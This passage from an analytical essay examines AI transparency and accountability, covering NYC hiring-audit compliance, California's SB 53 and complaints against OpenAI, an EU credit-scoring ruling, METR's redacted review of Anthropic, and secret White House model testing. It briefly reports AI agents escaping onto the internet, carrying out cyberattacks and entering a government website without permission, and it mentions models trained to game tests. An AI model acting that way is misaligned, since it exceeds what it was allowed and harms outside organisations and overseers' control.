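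Results also vary with the audience. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations misled people without experience of AI in 73.3% of the relevant cases, but experienced people in only 36.9%. Bar charts misled the experienced people more often, in 59% of cases. The researchers did not test these differences statistically. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes much further and lists, as one of its field's false assumptions, that explanations help people trust AI to the right degree. This criticism seems right about explanations that people passively read, but too sweeping if it also covers explanations with sources they can check.

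### Replies to the sceptics

Most of these critics still want some transparency, though they reject it as a complete solution. Ananny and Crawford call looking inside systems "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", but accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code. O'Neill's independent judges would need evidence to assess, and a regulator that knew nothing about the scoring model could not ask why it deducts 30 points for an address. The firm need not publish its formula, since confidential inspection or cryptographic proof might be enough.

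The experiments also tested only one use of transparency. Participants had to decide whether to follow a model's output, as a bank clerk does with a score. They were not trying to hold anyone to account, and in the study by Kim and colleagues they spent only about a minute on each question, whereas an auditor can study a model for weeks. The formula that distracted people pricing apartments also showed Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues where the model would fail. They could design their traps because they could see how much the formula added for a bathroom.

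Designers can also improve explanations by warning people about unusual cases, asking for an independent estimate first, or highlighting contradictions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one participant reported that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". This is a good reply to the claim that explanations can never help, but it assumes that whoever writes the explanation wants people to find mistakes, and the bank may not.

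The two sides could agree on a test for explanations. It would have to measure separately how often people accept correct outputs and how often they reject wrong ones, because overall accuracy can rise simply because people defer more. Sceptics should accept that an explanation works if it reliably helps people reject errors without making them reject good advice as well, and defenders should give it up if it keeps making errors harder to catch, even if people like it.

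Evidence about institutions is harder to get. Answering Fox's question requires comparing organisations that disclose similar information but face forums with different powers. A sceptic should be impressed if disclosure changed the conduct of companies that feared neither embarrassment nor penalties. O'Neill would presumably also want people to get better at telling trustworthy companies from untrustworthy ones, even if they trusted companies less overall. Defenders of transparency would have to reconsider their view if regulators with full information and the power to use it did no better than regulators with little information.

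## Does publishing information lead to anyone being held to account?

Two American laws provide some evidence of how companies behave when they are required to publish information. Experiments where people price apartments or judge used cars cannot show this. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to post bias audits of their hiring software. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models.

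People who think organisations answer to the public expect that when companies publish information, readers will notice bad conduct, embarrass the company and press officials to act. Defenders of delegation expect results only where the reader already has power over the company, as a large customer does. Those who think organisations answer to affected people would ask whether a rejected job candidate received anything she could use to contest the rejection. Supporters of expert authorities expect little to happen unless a competent official reads what companies publish and can penalise them. Those who think each audience needs its own account expect a technical report to achieve nothing if only lay readers see it. Sceptics expect companies to publish whatever makes them look good and carry on as before.

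Some results would distinguish between these predictions. If companies published unflattering facts and then improved without an official checking, the sceptics would be wrong and the expert authorities would look less necessary. If companies changed only after an official stepped in, the case for publishing to everyone would depend on whether the official had needed the information to be public.

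### Hiring audits in New York City

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

The auditor works out how often the tool favours each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and compares these rates. In the earlier example of the bank, the ratio between two groups was 0.7, below the American warning level of 0.8. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 must publish it, but Local Law 144 does not stop the employer from using the tool, however low the ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The hope was that candidates would avoid biased employers, and employers would therefore buy fairer software.

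Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked what employers had posted. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then verified what the students had found and asked the employers about anything the students might have missed.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
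|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants.

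Wright and colleagues explain why outsiders cannot conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

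Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a document proves nothing. They list seven possible reasons for the absence, which have very different legal implications.

| Why a searcher might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
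| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Perhaps, because the audit summary has to be conspicuous |

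Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right, but the researchers would have needed access to the employers' hiring managers to check.

### Audits that nobody posts

The audits that employers did post looked very good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Either New York's employers had unusually fair software, or the ones with bad results did not post their audits.

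The second explanation seems more likely. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. Wright and colleagues admit that the employer might have stopped using the software in New York, and it didn't answer when they asked.

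An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone suing it for discrimination, including the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Its lawyers may advise that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing. This fits the sceptics' prediction that organisations publish what flatters them. But it also suggests that publication can harm the powerful, since employers would have no reason to hide an audit that nobody could use against them.

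Candidates got very little from the law. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. None of the audits had enough information for a candidate to decide whether to apply. Candidates also could not tell whether a human recruiter would treat them any better, because no law makes employers publish figures about human recruiters. Employers may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

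Even a posted ratio may be hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their software from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors usually see the vendor's training data.

The law did change some conduct. One employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it. They don't know whether avoiding the tools reduces discrimination, because that depends on who does the screening instead.

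### The agency that was meant to check

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints. This is unsurprising because a candidate who finds no notice cannot tell whether she has anything to complain about. Candidates also cannot sue under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's staff rang the city's information line with questions about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the audits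 posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Both sets of officials had read the same published documents, so a lack of disclosure cannot explain the difference. The comptroller blamed the department's methods. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the technical questions. This strongly supports the view that published information needs an expert reader, but it also shows that appointing an official reader is not enough.

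Weak enforcement also affects an employer's decision about whether to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. (The law doesn't say whether violations are counted per tool, per candidate or per job advertisement.) If the department notices one problem in 17, as it did among those 32 companies, and always imposes the maximum for a full year, the expected fine is about $32,000. Even with this high estimate, an employer with a bad ratio could reasonably think that risking the fine is cheaper than publishing the ratio and helping somebody win a discrimination case.

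The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. The last promise is the most useful, because an official who watches a manager use a score can begin to judge whether the law covers the tool.

Wright and colleagues would go further and change the law to cover any system that turns candidates' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. They would also require employers to file audits in one public repository, and they suggest a minimum acceptable ratio. Broader coverage would help most, because outsiders could then work out which employers should have filed. A minimum ratio on its own might make matters worse, because an employer with a bad audit would have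 even more reason to hide it.

### What California requires, and who receives it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, after its bill number. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly described an early draft as focusing on transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". The law leaves companies less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them than New York's does. SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and its heavier duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

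According to AGORA's archived copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the large developers covered by the law give different information to different recipients.

| Who receives it? | What do they receive? | What can they do? |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Criticise the company and complain to officials |
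| The state's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, and confidential summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally, normally every three months | Review incidents and alert other parts of government |
| The Attorney General | Reports from employees, besides everything the company publishes | Sue for a penalty |
| The company's officers and directors | Concerns that employees have raised through an anonymous channel, at least once a quarter | Investigate and correct the problem |

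Like the Illinois act, the law concerns only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

A developer can break California's law by failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, or making a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It can also break the law by not following its own framework, so its published promises become legal duties. This is the most important difference from New York City, where employers only have to report a number. But because the company writes the promises, its lawyers have a reason to keep them vague.

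An outsider can compare a framework with a model report but can't see whether the company ran the tests, which an employee might know. The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection does not extend to disclosures to the press. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

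Legislators weakened the bill in its final stages. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made the risk assessments for internally used models confidential, even though a company may keep its most capable models internal for months, when outsiders cannot test them. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

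### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, tried to use the law almost immediately. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

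Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. In the same Fortune article, the Midas Project said that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. That seems right, because a company is not really bound by its own rule if it interprets the rule only when it becomes inconvenient.

In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. In September the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken the framework three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) sets out the complaint. The framework describes three tiers of risk, and the Midas Project reads it as committing OpenAI to assign each new model a tier in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss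 of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the reports on all three contained no tiers.

OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the new framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

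OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly supports each side. It states that it is the framework SB 53 requires, so OpenAI can't treat it as mere commentary. But it also says the company uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. It defines no tiers for manipulation, so the part of the complaint about manipulation is weak.

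The complaint about cyber offence is stronger, but it matters less because a reader could guess the missing number. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk under the older policy, meaning that Astra can carry out advanced attacks on its own. That closely matches the new framework's description of tier three.

OpenAI's defence looks weakest on loss of control. The Midas Project says the older policy contains no assessment of this risk, so a reader cannot translate ratings between that policy and the new framework. But OpenAI says in the new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did so for these models, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it did not, it has to explain why an estimate was inappropriate or impracticable for Astra, especially after models it was testing in July had broken out onto the internet.

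There is no sign that the state has acted on the allegation. In November California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its experimental agents, but the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Even if the Midas Project is right on every point and each release counts as one violation, the penalty for the missing tiers would be at most $3 million, compared with a possible $30 million before the final amendments.

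### What the state can verify

The law's defenders never expected publication alone to hold developers to account. *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes a bargain in which the state trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then verify what the developers say. Legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules for a technology that changes so quickly, and the disclosures are supposed to provide evidence for better rules later.

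This is a sensible reason to begin with transparency, and it means a year without a penalty is not necessarily a failure. But it also makes verification essential, because legislators who rely on unchecked claims may write worse rules than those who know they lack information.

California is still developing its ability to verify what developers publish. It can check fairly easily whether a developer has published a framework, explained a change within the required 30 days, and issued a report with each model. The Midas Project could check these things from public web pages. Finding out whether a developer's tests were any good is harder. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal risk assessments, but it does not require an independent audit or give the office a right to test a model. The Attorney General can use subpoenas, but they help only once someone suspects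 a problem.

Singer and colleagues say that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. There would have been much less to argue about in the dispute over OpenAI's tiers if the company's framework had said which assessments it would publish, and when. The study's contributors have close ties to both the state and AI companies, since one of the writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic, and one of the advisers for OpenAI.

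### Other enforcers and other penalties

Singer and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the developers the act covers. They will have to publish safety frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The table compares the four laws.

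| Law | Who enforces it? | Maximum penalty | Does it require independent audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | $1,500 per violation per day | Yes, of each tool for bias |
| California, SB 53 | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York State, RAISE Act | The Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation | No |
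| Illinois, SB 315 | The Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Yes, of compliance with the framework, from 2028 |

The three state laws apply to roughly the same companies, and the fines are too small to matter to any of them. The audits could make more difference. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will be able to read the records behind a framework, while Californians can read only the published version. If auditors regularly find failures that readers of the public documents missed, the case for relying on publication will look much weaker. If they find little, developers will be able to say the public was already accurately informed.

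*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a federal bill from two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The commission has more staff and more experience with misleading corporate claims than most state offices. How much it could deter companies would depend heavily on the bill's details, because under its general law against deceptive practices the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

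Eight days before Gold's report, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told the Senate that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The hiring audits partly support this claim. New York City made employers publish ratios without saying which ratios were unacceptable, so even an honest audit with a terrible result gave the department nothing to enforce. California avoided this problem by making companies' own promises binding. But, as with the Illinois audits, a developer that promises little still faces little risk of enforcement.

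### When something followed

Published information had consequences when someone with some power checked it against the law or against a company's conduct. The comptroller's staff compared the posted audits with the law's requirements and got a city department to promise reforms. California's lawyers compared OpenAI's public assurances about safe testing with what its agents had done, and they now accuse the company of misleading people. No court has yet decided whether they are right, but they could not have used the assurances if OpenAI had kept them private.

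People without that power achieved much less with the same documents. A job candidate who found a ratio of 0.7 could apply elsewhere. The Midas Project made a careful comparison and got a journalist to ask OpenAI about it, but OpenAI replied without making a correction. People who want organisations to answer to the public hope for more than this, but the complaint is now on record and the Attorney General could still take it up.

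In New York City, nobody had a list of the employers that should have posted an audit, and the officials in charge barely examined the employers that had posted one. California's law places a clear duty on a short list of large companies, but the state doesn't have to answer people who report a breach. The Attorney General may have looked into the missing tiers and found no violation, may be investigating in private, or may never have looked into them. The public can't tell which, just as a job candidate in New York can't tell whether an employer has no hiring software or is hiding its audit. Requiring the state to publish a short decision on each serious complaint would cost it little, and would also benefit OpenAI if the allegation is wrong.

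## Who decides what may be kept secret, and from whom?

California may have a good reason for not saying whether it is looking into OpenAI's missing risk tiers, since a company that knows about an investigation can prepare for it. Almost everyone accepts that organisations may keep some secrets, but people disagree about what they may keep from whom, and about who should decide when somebody objects.

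### Four reasons for secrecy

Organisations mostly give four reasons for withholding information about AI. Each is much stronger against some audiences than others.

| Reason | Strong against | Weak against |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Competitors, and therefore the public, since competitors can read whatever the public can | Regulators and courts, which don't sell rival products |
| Security | Anyone who might use the information to do harm, and therefore the public | Overseers who can store it safely |
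| Gaming | The people or companies that the rule judges | Regulators, courts and auditors |
| Privacy | Strangers who want to see somebody's data | The person whom the data describe |

EU law protects information as a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The scoring firm's formula would probably qualify. Telling one refused applicant what income she would have needed gives away very little of it, but telling every applicant could give away the whole lending rule. Setting the score in the earlier example equal to the bank's threshold of 600 and solving for income gives the income an applicant needs, in thousands of euros:

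14 + 0.8 × debt in thousands + 8 × missed payments + 6 if her district carries the deduction

For the woman the bank refused, this comes to 14 + 9.6 + 8 + 6 = 37.6. Because the rule contains only four numbers, a competitor who knew which factors counted could work them all out from the letters of four applicants with suitably different records. A model with thousands of numbers would be far harder to copy this way, but the firm's worry has some basis. An adviser who pooled applicants' letters to look for discrimination would be using the same method the firm fears.

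Gaming is a problem for governments as well as banks. If a government published the questions in its safety tests, developers could train their models on them, and a good result would then be weak evidence that a model was safe. Publishing the subjects of the tests and the pass mark would undermine the tests much less.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment under Article 15 of the GDPR. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling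 her more.

The firm had told CK little, mainly that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough, or at least that the firm had not properly explained why it could not say more. That decision became final, but the firm gave CK nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, accepted this, and CK then took the city to court.

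The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each item about her, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the firm's account. CK had good reason to check it, because the information the firm had sent her showed very good credit, although its assessment for the phone company had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

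The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the decision CK was trying to enforce. It held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither the formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would satisfy this right, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a firm from explaining it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

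The explanation must also let the person understand which of her data the firm used. The bank's letter to the loan applicant would probably fail this test if it said only that she needed a higher income, because she would not learn that a missed payment had counted against her. If CK's firm had produced two different results, it had to explain how it reached the one that lost her the contract.

The ruling takes the final decision about secrecy away from the firm. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court reasoned that neither side has an absolute right. Under the GDPR's preamble, trade secrets should be protected but should not lead a firm to refuse a person all information. Because the right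 balance depends on the facts of each case, the Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

CK may still never see the formula. But an authority acting for her can use it to check whether the explanation she received is true. It can also check other people's scores without showing them to her. The judge may let her see some or all of the protected material if she needs it to defend her rights. EU rules for lawsuits about stolen trade secrets offer a possible model. They let a judge limit who sees documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

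According to a commentary on Mondaq, the arrangement will burden supervisory authorities and raise questions about when and how firms should consult them. It also works only if the firm admits that it is withholding something. If the firm sends a vague letter and never mentions a secret, no authority will see the formula unless the applicant complains, and few people would pursue a phone contract as far as CK did.

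### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the study and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

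METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR saw more than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

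METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to redact any non-public information from the published report. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

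Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis, see how fragile its estimate is, and dispute its assumptions. The analysis uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests, and it shows scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

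She cannot check the unreleased models' scores, which matter a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress. He also reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further, which legislators deciding how urgently to act would particularly want to read. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

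### What the August report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. The public version stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its safety framework. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

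The public sentence was accurate if the estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it gave readers the impression that the company was safely below its threshold, which the private version would have corrected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

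The missing sentence probably could not have helped a competitor, because it expressed doubt about a number and revealed no technique. METR's criticism is therefore good evidence that outsiders should see the private version of such reports. It also suggests METR was not going easy on Anthropic to keep its access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR much more access in August.

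### A parliamentary committee asks to see the rest

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking it to supply METR's full safety report or justify each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic refused to supply it. White, its head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off".

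Her letter gives two different reasons for the redactions. If faster AI research is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive has suggested by calling on companies to "pace the frontier", publishing a way to speed it up would be reckless. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed without seeing the redacted passages. Byrne said the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

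In a second letter on 4 December, under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This weakens Anthropic's argument considerably, because members of Parliament do not train AI models. The copy could still leak, and the risk grows with every reader. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive details to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them by codename. A committee of politicians might struggle to match those precautions. Still, Lazar's argument that elected representatives should hear in private what the public cannot safely hear seems to fit this case well.

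The committee has little practical power over an American company. The US Congress has more, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic for the full report and anything else the company knows about the subject.

### The test the White House will not publish

In June 2026 President Trump gave officials 60 days to produce a framework for testing the most advanced AI models before release. On 4 August officials presented a draft to several companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in November, according to The Information.

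Under the framework, as relayed in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026), developers can volunteer a model up to 30 days before release, and the government then tests its cyber abilities using a classified system of benchmarks and shares the model with federal agencies and trusted companies. Most of the other details come from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which "trusted partners" would get early access to models, or whether they might include foreign governments.

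The public has also lost access to some of the test results. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration implemented the June order.

There are two good reasons to keep the benchmarks themselves secret. A detailed set of cyber tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass the tests or to appear harmless. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model, the list of participating companies or the government's legal authority. The administration also briefed the companies whose models it will test and kept the framework from everyone else, which is an odd choice if it is worried about developers gaming the tests.

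The secrecy may make the tests less useful to the government. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". An October analysis in Lawfare also described the administration's approach as licensing in practice.

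If that is right, the framework needs more openness than a voluntary service would. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that secret testing violates the rule of law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which usually wants more regulation than Cato does, compares AI with banking, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation and customers know that banks must meet strong standards. Because the two groups disagree about how much to regulate, their similar complaints are harder to dismiss as a disguised argument about regulation.

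A court could overrule the administration. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued four federal agencies over the framework. It says they have shared "almost no details" of how the framework works, who takes part, how the government selects companies or what law allows the reviews. American judges are usually reluctant to question claims about classified information, so the group is more likely to learn these details than to see the benchmarks.

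### Who should have the last word?

| | CK and the credit firm | METR and Anthropic | The public and the White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who withheld? | Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Anthropic | The administration |
| From whom? | The woman it had scored | Readers of METR's report, including a parliamentary committee | The public and companies it did not brief |
| Which outsiders may see more? | The data protection authority or a court | METR | The companies it briefed |
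| Do people know what is missing? | Only roughly | Yes, in outline | Mostly not |
| Who can overrule? | The authority or a court | Nobody under METR's agreement, though Congress could use a subpoena | A court or Congress |

The best argument for letting the party withholding information decide is that outsiders might otherwise see nothing. No law made Anthropic open its records to METR, and it might well have refused if METR could have published whatever it liked. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought it was worth accepting them to get the report.

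Releasing too much information is also harder to correct than withholding too much, because a company can be ordered to release more the next year, but competitors can't be made to forget what they have read. The owner of the information may be best placed to see this danger, because pieces that look harmless on their own can together reveal a secret, as four applicants' letters could reveal the bank's lending rule.

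But the party withholding information benefits from secrecy whether or not its reason is good. The credit firm invoked a trade secret while giving CK information that apparently contradicted its assessment of her. Anthropic's public report was worded more confidently than its private one. A third party can separate information that would help a competitor from information that is merely embarrassing, and release only the latter. Showing information to a third party is also much safer than publishing it if that party has a legal duty of secrecy, as the staff of a data protection authority do even after they leave office.

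But a third party has to understand what it is reading. A data protection authority can probably judge whether a refusal letter would reveal a credit formula. Judging whether a chart of training results would help a rival laboratory requires knowing how such laboratories work, and most people who know that work at one. METR has the expertise but no power to overrule Anthropic. A government testing body might have both, but a government can be as secretive as any company, as the White House has just shown.

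The risk of an irreversible leak is a good reason to keep information secret until somebody has reviewed it, but not to let the party withholding it be the only reviewer. The case for letting that party be the only reviewer is strongest when a company voluntarily gives outsiders access and they can tell readers what is missing, as METR could. It is weakest for the White House, which is keeping the rules secret from the citizens on whose behalf it claims to apply them.

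Anthropic could still compromise by letting two or three members of Byrne's committee and a technical adviser read the report on its premises without taking notes. Illinois will let developers set the same terms for their auditors. If Anthropic refused even this compromise, the danger of helping other developers would no longer be a convincing reason to withhold the report.

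## Who must be told when an AI system causes harm outside the company?

Byrne's committee can argue with Anthropic about redactions because it knows that METR's report exists. But an organisation may not know that another company's AI agent has been inside its computers, so it has no reason to ask about it. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing got into a website run by an Australian government agency, and OpenAI did not tell the agency for 83 days.

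### Who gets a notice under American law

The United States has no general law requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Several narrower rules apply instead, and who must be told depends on the rule.

| Rule | Who receives the notice? | What triggers it? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
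| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules for listed companies | Investors | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement |
| Data-breach laws of the 50 states | People whose data leaked, and sometimes a regulator | Exposure of certain kinds of personal information | Varies by state |
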